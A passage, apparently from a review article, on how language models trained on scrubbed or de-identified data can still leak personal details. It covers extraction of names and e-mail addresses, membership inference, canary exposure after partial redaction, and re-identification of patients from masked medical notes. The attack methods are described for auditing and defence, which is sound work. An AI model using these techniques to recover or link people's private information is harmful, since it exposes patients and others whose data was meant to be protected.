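| Perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |

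Random guessing among 100 candidates is right 1% of the time, so the scrubbed model did not help the attacker guess the names. The model trained with differential privacy still helped somewhat, because differential privacy's guarantee covers single records and names recur across records. The undefended models leaked names about in proportion to how often they occurred in the training data, including some that occurred only once. The differentially private models never produced a name that occurred only once.

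Undefended models leaked less on the other two collections. Extraction recovered 7% of the names in the e-mails and 14% of those in the reviews. Candidate inference was right 50% of the time on the e-mails and 28% on the reviews. Lukas and colleagues suggest that court cases and e-mails are more vulnerable to candidate inference than reviews because they repeat names in similarly structured sentences.

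Scrubbing raised perplexity the most, probably in part because the scrubber removed so much text. The researchers also trained a model on the original text and masked identifiers in its output, which raised perplexity from 9 to 14, the same as with differential privacy.

Perplexity can also understate how much scrubbing degrades a model. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, scrubbing raised perplexity only from 2.37 to 2.47 for medical conversations and from 2.25 to 2.37 for legal ones. The same study also tested the models on tasks that require personal details, such as drafting an e-mail to the user's doctor. The scrubbed models had learned to write placeholders like PERSON, which appeared in 36% of their medical replies and 15% of their legal ones, but in none of the unscrubbed models' replies.

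### Why a scrubbed model still reveals which records it saw

With differential privacy, membership inference was no better than guessing, but some names could still be extracted. Scrubbing stopped the extraction of tagged names, but membership inference still reached an AUC of 0.82.

A membership test adds up small increases in log-likelihood over the whole record, so it does not need the names. Even with several names masked, a court record keeps most of its wording, because the average record has 88 tokens and a name takes about four.

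Extraction can reveal someone's personal information to an attacker who knows nothing about the training data, but a membership test requires the attacker to already have the record or something close to it.

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, found the same gap in a more recent model. They asked whether a developer accused of using copyrighted text could hide the traces by altering the text before training. They fine-tuned all of the roughly 3 billion parameters in Llama-3.2-3B for three passes over each of five collections: scientific papers, biomedical papers, Wikipedia, web pages and forum posts. In one version, they deleted only names, numbers and dates. In another, they used language models to reword the prose but keep the facts. In a third, they also used language models to reword the prose, but replaced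 the facts with placeholders and removed headers and similar structure. They ran nine membership attacks, always using the original text of the records.

| Training text | Average AUC | Average true-positive rate at 1% false positives | The same rate for the attack with a reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96–0.97 | 95% | 100% |
| Names, numbers and dates deleted | 0.91–0.95 | 50–88% | 97–100% |
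| Reworded, facts kept | 0.79–0.86 | 18–43% | 75–97% |
| Reworded, facts and structure removed | 0.63–0.73 | 4–15% | 18–60% |

The ranges cover the five collections. Deleting the facts hardly affected the attack that used a reference model, which still identified nearly every member. Rewording the text but keeping the facts gave the records more protection than deleting the facts but keeping the wording, so most of the signal must come from the wording. Before fine-tuning, the attacks did about as well as guessing. A classifier given only the words in a record also scored close to 0.5, so an obvious difference between members and non-members is unlikely to explain the results.

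The fine-tuning method also affects how well an attack works. Ertan and colleagues repeated the experiment with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. On the original text, the simplest attack had an AUC between about 0.65 and 0.71, compared with almost exactly 1 under full fine-tuning.

*Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal, 2025) reports a similar pattern in hospital text. In its largest model, masking direct identifiers lowered the share of patients whom a membership test detected in the training data from 31% to only 27%.

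A successful membership test is also weak evidence that an attacker can extract a secret, so an auditor concerned with both risks has to test for both. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 e-mail addresses and phone numbers in the training data of four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, repeating each one between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted each model with the text before each secret and checked whether it produced the secret. In several models, one of the membership scores separated planted records from unseen ones with an AUC above 0.96. The same score predicted which planted secrets could be extracted with an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. Exposure did somewhat better, at 0.69.

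### How much of the zero is built into the test

The 0% for extraction from scrubbed models needs a caveat, which Lukas and colleagues state themselves. They used the taggers that scrubbed the training text to list the names that counted as leaks and to find names in the model's output. The effect on the score depends on how consistently the taggers caught a name:

- If they caught it everywhere, the model never saw it, and the zero is correct.
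- If they missed it everywhere, the model trained on it and may output it. But the name is not on the list, so the score stays at zero.
- If they caught it in some sentences and missed it in others, it is on the list and also in the scrubbed text. A leak of this kind could raise the score.

The zero is therefore partly a result of the experiment's design. It is still informative, because taggers depend on context and must have missed some copies of names they caught elsewhere, yet the attack recovered almost none of them. Lukas and colleagues cite recall of 77% to 93% for taggers on a human-labelled benchmark. They describe their leakage figures as lower bounds and conclude that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leakage.

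The problem only partly affects the 1% figure for candidate inference, because the attacker supplies the names and the model's output doesn't need to be tagged. However, the taggers still determined which gaps were tested.

If a phone number appears 50 times and a scrubber catches 90% of the copies, five remain. In experiments by Noor and colleagues, 16% of the secrets planted five times could be extracted from Llama-3.2-1B and 47% from Gemma-2-2B, but almost none from Gemma-3-1B. With 20 copies, the share for the Llama model was 95%. These figures may be too high for ordinary text, because the copies were identical and part of the training taught the models to output personal details. Still, they suggest that the number of missed copies can matter more than the tagger's overall recall.

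When the same researchers trained with differential privacy at ε = 5, they extracted none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts, even those with 50 copies. Some models became much less useful. The Llama model's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%.

A fairer test of scrubbing needs a list of identifiers that does not come from the scrubber. Lukas and colleagues considered using 1,268 court cases labelled by humans, but found the set too small for training with differential privacy. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* used invented people in its medical and legal conversations, so the researchers knew every identifier and found that Presidio left 38% of the locations unmasked. They measured the usefulness of models trained on scrubbed data but reported attacks only on models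 trained on unscrubbed data, so the study does not show how many of the unmasked locations an attacker could recover.

### Scrubbing the question but not the answer

In October 2026, Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI published evidence from canary experiments that it is risky to scrub an identifier from the input but miss it in the target reply. One experiment used Banking77, a public collection of customers' questions to a bank, each labelled with what the customer wants. The researchers added an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code to 64 of the questions. The target reply always contained the label, the name and the code. In one version the question also contained the code, and in the other the word "redacted" replaced it. After training, the researchers hid the code in every question and ranked all 10,000 possible codes by the probability the model gave them.

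In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, the median exposure stayed below 1.2 through 64 appearances when the code had been visible in the question. A canary the model has not memorised has an exposure of 1. When the code had been redacted, the median reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 appearances. The contrast was even stronger in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, which the team trained with codes in screenshots. Its median was 1.39 after 128 appearances with the code visible, but it reached the maximum of 14.29 after four with the code redacted.

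A further test confirmed that the models were copying the visible codes. When the researchers put a different code in the question, the GPT-OSS model trained on visible codes gave the new code every time.

In another test, the screenshot showed the code's last eight characters in reverse order, with each letter and digit shifted by four places. The median exposure after four appearances was 8.76, between the results for visible and redacted codes, even though the model could in principle have worked out the code from the screenshot. A random pseudonym in the question would not help the model in this way, because no rule connects it to the real number in the answer. Pseudonymising only the questions would therefore probably be as risky as redacting only the questions.

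Copying offers this protection only when the training objective excludes the input. The GPT-2 models in the experiments by Lukas and colleagues learned to predict every token, so they could memorise even the first mention of a name. Details that appear only in the input can still be memorised. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examined such details and found that fine-tuning on a small set of real pathology records increased the memorisation of names, although total leakage fell compared with the original model.

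How much a model retains of a missed identifier also depends on when it appears in training. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters. When it was constant, canaries that appeared eight times in the first fifth of training had a median exposure of 3.68 in GPT-OSS-20B, while those in the last fifth reached the maximum. When it fell during training, the median was 8.76 for early canaries and 1.32 for late ones.

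As in the team's e-mail experiments, exposure also rose when other canaries appeared more often. If real identifiers behave the same way, the risk from an identifier that a scrubber missed depends partly on how many others it missed. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that their codes were synthetic and that the results show trends, not leakage rates for real records.

### From small models to current ones

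GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards, and Lukas and colleagues trained their undefended and scrubbed models on one narrow dataset until the models stopped improving on unseen text. A large model that sees a record once among trillions of tokens has much less opportunity to memorise it. The 23% extraction rate and the AUC of 0.82 therefore can't be used as estimates for today's large pre-trained models, but they are more relevant to an organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own records.

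Within a model family, larger models tend to leak more. Extraction recovered 9% of the names in court cases from the smallest GPT-2, 13% from the next size and 23% from GPT-2 Large. However, reconstruction was less successful on the largest version (13%) than on GPT-2 Large (18%). *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* found a similar trend in newer models. The attacker had a summary of a person's symptoms and five guesses at their e-mail address. Fine-tuning raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and by 13.8 points in one with 14 billion, but did not raise it in the model with 3 billion.

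That study also raises the objection that, in experiments on public text such as court cases and Enron e-mails, fine-tuning may only make names from pre-training easier to extract. Discarding the names that the original model produces reduces this problem but does not remove it, since a model can have memorised a name without producing it in a sample. Using invented people avoids the problem, because no earlier training text contains them.

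The study also used invented people in its test on a commercial model. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash on the unscrubbed medical conversations and attacked it through its public interface, which shows only the 20 most probable next tokens. Given only a person's name, they found that person's e-mail address within 50 guesses 13.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning. The restricted access did not prevent the leak from this much more capable model, but the experiment had no scrubbed version of Gemini for comparison.

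## Experiments that add or remove personal data and train again

Developers rarely train a model once on a fixed set of text. They add new data, delete records when people ask them to, and fine-tune the model for other uses. Each of these changes can affect what the model reveals about people whose records stayed the same.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tested this with e-mail addresses. They inserted addresses from the Enron corpus into Wikipedia articles, each exactly once. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on this text for three passes and saved a checkpoint, or copy of the model, after every 10% of a pass.

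The researchers tested each checkpoint with 25,000 ten-token prompts taken at random from web pages. The model generated up to 256 tokens for each prompt, always choosing the most probable next token, and the researchers searched the output for addresses from the training text. The original model had produced none of these addresses from the same prompts.

They sorted the results into four kinds of memorisation:

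| Kind | What happens to the address |
|---|---|
| Immediate | The attack extracts it at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it |
| Retained | The attack extracts it at one checkpoint and again at the next |
| Forgotten | The attack extracts it at one checkpoint but not at the next |
| Assisted | The attack fails at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it but succeeds at a later one |

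Assisted cases accounted for up to a third of the memorisation. Late in training, about three times as many addresses became extractable with this delay as immediately. The attack used only one set of prompts, so other prompts might have extracted some of the assisted addresses earlier.

### What makes an old address extractable

Borkar and colleagues tested whether these addresses would still have become extractable if the model had trained on different text after seeing them. For four of the addresses, they repeated the training between the point where the model first saw the address and the point where the attack first succeeded, seven times per address and with fresh text each time. The address became extractable in only about 36% of the trials, so the content of the later text matters.

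They suspected overlapping n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Suppose a model trains early on an address containing the name Marta Oyelaran, and later on a passage about somebody else called Oyelaran. Training on the later passage makes the surname more probable, which may be enough for the model to output Marta's address.

The researchers tested this by removing the overlap. For each checkpoint, they listed the assisted addresses, deleted every sequence containing the names in those addresses from the latest stretch of training text, and retrained from the previous checkpoint. Across 30 checkpoints and five training runs, all but 10 of the 177 assisted cases disappeared after the deletion.

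This is good evidence that similar names are a major cause. However, fresh text without the filter had already prevented extraction in about 64% of the earlier trials, so the 94% should be compared with that figure, which comes from only four addresses. Scrubbing names from later training data would probably remove much of this trigger, even for people whose details the model saw earlier.

### Adding some people's data and removing other people's

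In another experiment, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-2 XL. The first trained on 10% of the addresses, the second on those plus another 10%, and so on up to the full set. This time the models chose each token at random from the 40 most probable. From the first 10% of addresses, the attack extracted 5 when the model had trained on no others and 39 when it had trained on the full set. The researchers put the largest increase at about 7.5 times. In 41 of 45 comparisons, a model trained on more addresses leaked more of the old ones.

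The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. When GPT-2 XL always chose the most probable token, the number of old addresses extracted barely changed, from 3 with the first model to 4 with the last. When the researchers used records of congressional hearings instead of Wikipedia articles, random sampling extracted 3 old addresses from the first model and 1,201 from the last. With Gemma 2B, a newer model from Google, the number rose from 11 to 1,113 even without random sampling. A model trained on more addresses probably writes addresses more often, which gives each old one more chances to appear.

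Removing personal data can also expose other people. In one experiment, researchers extracted addresses from a model, deleted those addresses from the training text and fine-tuned the original model again. When they repeated the attack with the same prompts, they extracted different addresses. They needed four rounds of deletion before the attack produced none. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones.

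Retraining always changes a model slightly, so the researchers also trained five models on the unchanged data. The models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than any of these five. The newly exposed addresses were among the more probable ones in the first model, so they were probably close to being extractable from the start.

Given these results, a developer who honours one person's deletion request cannot assume that everyone else's risk stays the same. A scrubber that catches some addresses may likewise change the risk for those it misses. But the results do not mean that deletion increases leakage overall. The exposed addresses were well under 0.1% of the total, and their number eventually fell to zero.

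### Personal details that appear only in the input

GPT-2 XL learned to predict the addresses themselves. In many applications the model has no reason to output personal details, because they appear only in the input. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, by researchers in Munich, examined this case with three datasets:

- about 30,000 synthetic financial documents in seven languages, which the model had to classify
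- 2,553 German pathology reports, from which it had to extract facts about tumours
- 26,306 German discharge letters from an orthopaedic department, for which it had to write the follow-up plan, with personal details masked in the target replies.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, then gave it the 50 tokens that came before a name in the training data and checked whether it continued with that name. In an easier version, they also supplied the name's first letter. They counted matches with the right name and, separately, matches with any name in the dataset. The numbers in brackets are counts of distinct names.

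| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Financial documents, right name | 3,402 (1,758) | 3,601 (1,720) |
| Pathology reports, right name | 0 | 0 |
| Discharge letters, right name | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Discharge letters, right name, first letter given | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Discharge letters, any name | 1,940 (719) | 1,604 (1,334) |
| Discharge letters, any name, first letter given | 9,638 (3,974) | 11,754 (4,453) |

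The second column can't be interpreted without the first. Llama had never trained on the hospital's private letters before fine-tuning, so it must have guessed the names it matched at that stage or taken them from clues in the prompt. In the financial documents, fine-tuning added only 199 matches to the original model's 3,402, and the number of distinct names fell.

The rise from 25 to 91 was also unusually large. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with four other random seeds, they found 29, 36, 36 and 36 matches. Fine-tuning therefore increased the number of matches, usually by about ten, but did not increase the number of distinct names.

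For pathology reports, the evidence on names is unclear. In one of the study's tables, matches with any name rise from 6 to 11 after fine-tuning, but in another, apparently based on a different count, they fall from 196 to 81.

A comparison with the original model is still necessary when prompts are stronger. When the researchers described the task as recovering lost data, matches with any name in the discharge letters rose from 1,604 to 46,186, but the original model produced 45,637 matches with the same prompt.

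Larger models did not consistently leak more after fine-tuning. Given the first letter of a name, Llama 3.1 8B matched the right name 83 times before fine-tuning and 48 times after. The 1B version assigned higher probabilities to the names after fine-tuning, but this could reflect familiarity with the style of German discharge letters as well as memorisation.

### Why frequency predicted so little

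The Munich researchers also compared how often each name occurred in the discharge letters with how often the attack produced it. The link was weak, with an R² of 0.237, so a straight-line fit accounts for about 24% of the variation in how often the attack produced each name. The slope was 0.047, so a name with 100 more occurrences in the training data appeared, on average, about five more times in the attack's output.

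Other experiments show a much clearer effect of repetition. Lukas and colleagues found that names leaked roughly in proportion to how often they occurred. In *Randomized Masked Finetuning*, Joshi and Smith (2025) used 10,000 Enron e-mails in which the most common address appeared 879 times. They kept the first copy of each address and replaced every later copy with an invented address of similar form. This reduced the share of extractable addresses by 81% on average and raised perplexity by only about 6%.

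Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, inserted documents chosen by coin toss into a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For scientific papers inserted up to 32 times, the average increase in log-likelihood was almost exactly proportional to the number of copies.

The results may differ because the studies measured different things. Suppose names that occur 10 times have a 2% chance of leaking and names that occur 20 times have a 4% chance. The average risk is then proportional to frequency, but knowing a particular name's frequency barely helps predict whether it will leak. A low R² is therefore compatible with a strong average effect. Banaei and colleagues also found large differences between individual documents.

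The count used in Munich is also noisy. It includes any name in the dataset that the model happened to generate, and the original model generated thousands of them.

How names are used in training may also matter. The researchers suggest that memorisation depends more on the surrounding text and on whether a name helps with the task. Some of the most frequent names were in the letters' headers, which were irrelevant to the follow-up plan, and the model memorised these names only when the learning rate was about ten times higher. In the experiments by Lukas and colleagues, by contrast, the GPT-2 models had to predict every name in their training text.

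The most frequent names in the Munich data were also the ones in unusual positions, so the data cannot show which explanation is right. To find out, researchers would need to insert invented names into the inputs and choose at random how often each one appears. Until then, developers have good reason to remove repeated copies of personal details, but little reason to assume that rare names are safe.

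### Four ways to reduce leakage after fine-tuning

The same study compared four defences on the discharge letters. The first was differential privacy, with ε = 6. The second was unlearning, in which the researchers trained the fine-tuned model further to make a sample of the names less probable. The third, regularisation, applied a similar penalty during fine-tuning. In the fourth, preference training, they trained the fine-tuned model to prefer texts with the personal details masked over the unmasked versions.

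The table gives results for Llama 3.2 1B. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three to five runs, and the task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plans match the real ones.

| Training | Right name, first letter given | Any name, no letter given | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 1,940 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 46 ± 26 | 1,562 ± 1,073 | 0.72 |
| Differential privacy | 27 ± 6 | 327 ± 149 | 0.70 |
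| Unlearning | 29 ± 4 | 1,631 ± 656 | 0.70 |
| Preference training | 31 ± 6 | 1,343 ± 1,118 | 0.72 |
| Regularisation (one run) | 6,841 | 5,388 | 0.68 |

Differential privacy did best on both counts, though it slightly reduced task performance. The researchers point out that even the best methods reduced direct memorisation by only about 40%. But the model already scored 25 before fine-tuning, so differential privacy removed nearly all of the increase that fine-tuning caused. Many of the remaining matches may not be leaks from the letters.

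Regularisation made the problem much worse in the one reported run. The 6,841 matches contained only 142 distinct names, so the model was repeating a small group of names.

The ranking changed with model size and with the attack. In Llama 3.1 8B, preference training cut matches with the right name from 48 to 3, while differential privacy left 50. Matches with any name fell from 5,469 to 18 with preference training and to 1,177 with differential privacy. When the attacker drew 32 random continuations per prompt from the 1B model, unlearning and preference training reduced the matches from 71 to just over 40, but differential privacy did not reduce them.

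Preference training teaches the model to write a mask where a name would go, so a low count may mean that the model still stores the name but no longer outputs it. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens when somebody trains the model again.

### Whether memorised details survive later training

Most chat models go through instruction tuning, which trains them on examples of requests and good replies. Many then go through preference training and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Developers might hope that these stages overwrite personal details learned earlier.

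Banaei and colleagues applied the full official post-training recipe for OLMo 2 1B to the model with the inserted documents and to an otherwise identical model without them. On average, 89% of the increase in log-likelihood remained. Traces faded much more during the earlier stage of training on 50 billion tokens. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of that stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. These figures are about the wording of whole documents, so they do not show how often a name or phone number survives.

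Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tested whether diffusion language models reveal personal details from their training data. These models start with gaps and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides, rather than writing from left to right. This suits an attacker who has a scrubbed copy of the training data. After the researchers fine-tuned one such model, LLaDA-8B, on 10,000 unscrubbed Enron e-mails, it correctly filled in 40.5% of the blanked-out e-mail addresses and 28.9% of the phone numbers, up from 1.4% and 0.3% before fine-tuning.

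Wang and Asokan then continued training the model on Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions and replies, and repeated four weaker attacks that reveal only part of the surrounding text. All four recovered fewer e-mail addresses than before, but three recovered as many phone numbers as before or slightly more. The researchers suggest that instruction data overwrites e-mail addresses more because it resembles them more than it resembles random digits. The slight increases could be chance, because the weaker attacks had recovered only a few per cent of the phone numbers before the extra training, with large differences between runs.

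Later training can also make memorised details easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three chat models, which had already memorised some Enron e-mail addresses, on 1,052 factual questions unrelated to e-mail addresses. They then asked the models for the addresses of 200 people, excluding any address that follows a common pattern such as first name, dot, last name.

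| Model | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 refused requests exactly as often as before, so greater willingness to answer does not explain its increase. The models never produced any of the 100 invented addresses used as a check. That check is limited, because the invented addresses contained arbitrary digits that nobody would guess, while a real address in a less common company format might be guessable. The table also shows each model's best checkpoint, which makes the increase look somewhat larger than it would at a typical checkpoint. Still, these problems alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 15.5% to 37%.

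Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, controlled for guessing more directly. They compared a model trained on certain pairs of names and e-mail addresses with a matched model that had not seen those pairs. After the same additional fine-tuning, recovery rose from 42% to 63% in the first model but did not rise in the second. The effect was much weaker when the addresses had no regular relation to the names or after deliberate unlearning.

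Such controls are particularly important for personal details because these details are short. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper considers it well established that fine-tuning can bring out text memorised in earlier training, but rejects the headline figures of a study on copyrighted books because it counted matches of only five words. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens before they rule out coincidence. An e-mail address is much shorter than that, so evidence that a model memorised one has to come from a comparison with a model that never saw it.

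### Which training stages an audit has to cover

A hospital could test its fine-tuned model for every identifier in its own notes, find none, and still miss an address from the pre-training data that fine-tuning had made extractable. Borkar and colleagues therefore recommend that audits cover all the data in a model's training history.

Most organisations don't have access to the pre-training data of the models they use, but they can still run the same prompts before and after their own training, including prompts about people whose details are likely to be on the web, such as the hospital's doctors. A rise in correct answers about those people would be a warning sign even if none of them appears in the notes.

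Developers also need to repeat an audit after every substantial update, including one that only deletes records. Zhang and Mireshghallah found little change in general knowledge or refusal rates, so the usual checks before a release would probably not have caught the extra leakage. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, other people will do the later training, so the developer can fine-tune a copy on harmless data before release and test that copy as well.

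## Tests on de-identified medical notes and on models trained on them

Hospitals de-identify notes so that outside researchers can read them and developers can train models on them. Someone who has the notes can try to identify the patients directly, but someone who has only a trained model must first extract information from it. Apart from what it learned in earlier training, a model cannot reveal more about patients than its training notes contain, so attacks on the notes themselves show how much a model could leak from them.

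### Matching notes to patients

A linkage attack combines the details left in de-identified data with a second source that includes names. In the best-known case, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney used public records to identify the governor of Massachusetts in medical data that had no names. *Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits her work with shaping the Safe Harbor list. Sweeney's data was a table, with a column for each detail. In free text, an attacker first has to find or infer the details, and language models can do both.

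Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), in *DIRI*, built a system that matches masked notes to patients. They tested it on records of heart-failure patients at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York:

1. A de-identification tool masks the identifiers it detects in the notes.
2. One network turns each masked note into an embedding. Another does the same for each patient's profile, which can include gender, date of birth, address, record number and the date of the note.
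3. The researchers train both networks so that each note's embedding matches the right patient's profile better than any other.
4. They then give the system masked notes about other patients and count how often the best match is the right person.

The most effective of the three tools tested was a tagger based on ClinicalBERT, a medical version of Google's early language model BERT. With almost nothing masked, DIRI found the right patient for about 90% of notes. With 5% of the text masked, it found the right patient for about 40%. When the tagger had masked everything it detected, over 20% of the text, DIRI still found the right patient for 9%. A random guess among several thousand patients would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

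The 9% comes from imperfectly scrubbed notes, so it does not show that one in eleven patients can be identified from a perfectly scrubbed one. The researchers found that indirect identifiers explained about half of the correct matches among heavily masked notes. In one case, age, gender and city of origin were enough, because no other patient in the database shared all three. Safe Harbor requires the removal of cities, so a tagger that met the standard would have prevented that match. Some taggers miss much more. Burkin cites a trained tagger that found only 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, where dictionary-based tools found 97%.

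The researchers also made matching easier by choosing, for each patient, a note that contained many of the profile's details near the beginning. An early version of the system that used the first note on file identified only 5% of patients, apparently before any masking. The 9% figure is therefore probably too high for ordinary notes.

DIRI was a weak attacker, however. Its two networks have fewer than 250 million parameters in total, and they sometimes matched a note to the wrong patient with high confidence even though an address or record number was still visible. A larger model would probably not make that mistake.

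### Inferring details that the scrubber removed

Jiang and colleagues tested whether an attacker can recover removed details from the rest of the note. They give the example of a pregnant patient who loves dressage. With her date of birth and postal code removed, a reader can still tell that she is a woman and guess that she lives in a wealthy area.

The researchers collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large hospital system in New York, and de-identified them with Philter, a widely used rule-based tool. The attack had two stages.

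In the first stage, they fine-tuned BERT models to predict six attributes from the scrubbed notes:

- the patient's sex
- the year of the note, from 2012 to 2021
- the month of the note
- the patient's borough of New York, or "other"
- whether the patient's postal code has an above-median or below-median income
- whether the patient's insurance is public or private

In the second stage, the attacker searches a patient database for everybody who matches the predictions and picks one of them at random. The six attributes have 5,760 possible combinations, so correct predictions can narrow a long list considerably. The attacker can also accept the two or three most likely values of an attribute. The group is then more likely to include the patient, but a random pick from it is less likely to be right:

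chance of success = chance that the group includes the patient × 1 / size of the group

For example, if a group of 100 people includes the patient 34% of the time, the chance of success is 0.34%, or about one patient in 290. This was the highest rate the researchers found across all settings. An attacker who ignored the note and guessed the most common values succeeded at most 0.0091% of the time, so using the notes made success about 37 times more likely.

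The models predicted sex with over 99.7% accuracy, but Safe Harbor lets hospitals keep a patient's sex and the year of a note, so recovering these does not reveal a failure of scrubbing. The month and the borough are details that a hospital must remove. The models predicted the month only a little better than chance. For the borough, the researchers compared three versions of the text:

| What the model could read | AUC for predicting the borough |
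|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 0.59 |
| Scrubbed note | 0.78 |
| Original note | 0.83 |

Scrubbing removed little of the information about where patients live. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a medically useful note always reveals something about the patient's identity, because illness, income and neighbourhood are correlated. The 0.59 result supports this in principle, but a diagnosis alone was only a weak clue. Some of the difference between 0.59 and 0.78 may come from place names that Philter missed rather than from hobbies or other harmless details.

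### How much the attacks depend on hospital records

Both attacks assume an attacker with unusual access. In Jiang and colleagues' attack, the attacker has a database of all the hospital's patients and, for training, notes labelled with the correct attributes. Their models beat random guessing when trained on as few as 1,000 labelled notes. DIRI needs a profile of each patient and tens of thousands of other notes masked by the same tool.

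A hospital employee or someone who bought a stolen database could have all of this, but they would already know who the patients were and might also have their diagnoses. The attack would give them only what else the notes contain.

Jiang and colleagues reply that attackers can find substitutes, such as American voter lists, which give names, addresses, birth dates and sex. However, voter lists do not show who went to the hospital, when, or with what insurance, and they would include many people who were never patients. If a list has ten times as many people in every group, a random pick is a tenth as likely to be right, so a success rate of 0.34% falls to 0.034%.

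The same arithmetic weakens the paper's estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. Jiang and colleagues get this figure by applying their 0.34% to the 278 million people who live in American cities. It would be right only if the attacker had, for each of those people, a patient list about as short as the experiment's, which covered about 17,000 patients.

Other assumptions make the rate too low. A real attacker would look up the members of the final group online instead of picking one at random, and could use a much more capable model than BERT. The rate is also an average over patients, most of whom have common conditions. Somebody looking for Marta Oyelaran, the falconer with Fabry disease, would not need to predict her borough or her insurance if her occupation stayed in the note.

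### Three kinds of harm from a trained model

Someone who has only the trained model cannot read the notes, so what they can learn depends on what they already know. Three harms are possible, and a test for one can give very little information about the others.

| Harm | What the attacker typically starts with | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that someone was a patient | A copy of the person's note | Tests whether the note was in the training data |
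| Learning a diagnosis | The person's name | Checks which conditions the model associates with the name |
| Recovering a name | A scrubbed note, or nothing | Gets the model to output the name |

A membership test can indicate to an attacker who already has a person's note whether that note was in a model's training data. Vakili and Dalianis (2023), in *Using Membership Inference Attacks to Evaluate Privacy-Preserving Language Modeling Fails*, mention that this could reveal whether the patient has visited a particular set of clinics. The attacker can already read any diagnosis in the note, but if those clinics treat only addiction, the test reveals a diagnosis that the note perhaps does not mention.

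### Testing a classifier for membership

A model can reveal whether a record was in its training data even if it doesn't generate text. In *De-identification is not always enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) attacked a classifier that takes a discharge summary and outputs a probability for each of 50 common medical codes. They trained it on notes from MIMIC-III, a large collection of de-identified records from intensive-care patients in Boston.

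Classifiers tend to be more confident about notes they trained on. The attacker removes the identifiers from the target's note, runs it through the classifier and passes the 50 probabilities it outputs to a second model, which predicts whether the note was in the training data.

With 8,066 training notes, the attack had an AUC of 0.79. At its best threshold, the true-positive rate was 47 percentage points above the false-positive rate, a difference the researchers call the attacker's advantage. If half of the notes tested had been in the training data, the attack would be right about 74% of the time.

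The attack would be much less reliable if members were rare. Suppose it catches 60% of members and wrongly flags 13% of non-members, which also gives an advantage of 47 points. If only one in 100 of the people tested was in the training data, fewer than one in twenty of those flagged would be members. Sarkar and colleagues do not report the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which would show whether the attack can identify some patients with near certainty.

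The test was also a worst case, because the researchers trained the second model on the classifier's own outputs for notes whose membership they knew. A real attacker would normally have to train a shadow model, an imitation of the target, on similar notes and hope it behaves the same way. But stronger attack methods exist, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites evidence that standard shadow-model attacks substantially underestimate leakage.

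That paper also warns that the small training sets common in medicine make models more vulnerable. Sarkar and colleagues did not find this pattern. When they halved the number of training notes, the advantage fell from 47 to 38 points, while the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.71 to 0.70. Cutting the maximum length of the notes from 4,000 tokens to 1,500 lowered the advantage to 39 points but reduced the F1 score further, to 0.65.

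The study shows that membership inference can work after de-identification, but not how much de-identification helped, because the researchers had no classifier trained on the original notes for comparison.

Results for other medical models are weaker. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) tested Llemr, an open model that answers questions about sequences of events in de-identified records, such as laboratory tests and prescriptions. The researchers found limited leakage.

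### Synthetic notes made from real ones

*SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy in medical language models, argues that replacing real notes with synthetic ones removes the risk from indirect identifiers because no synthetic record corresponds to one real patient.

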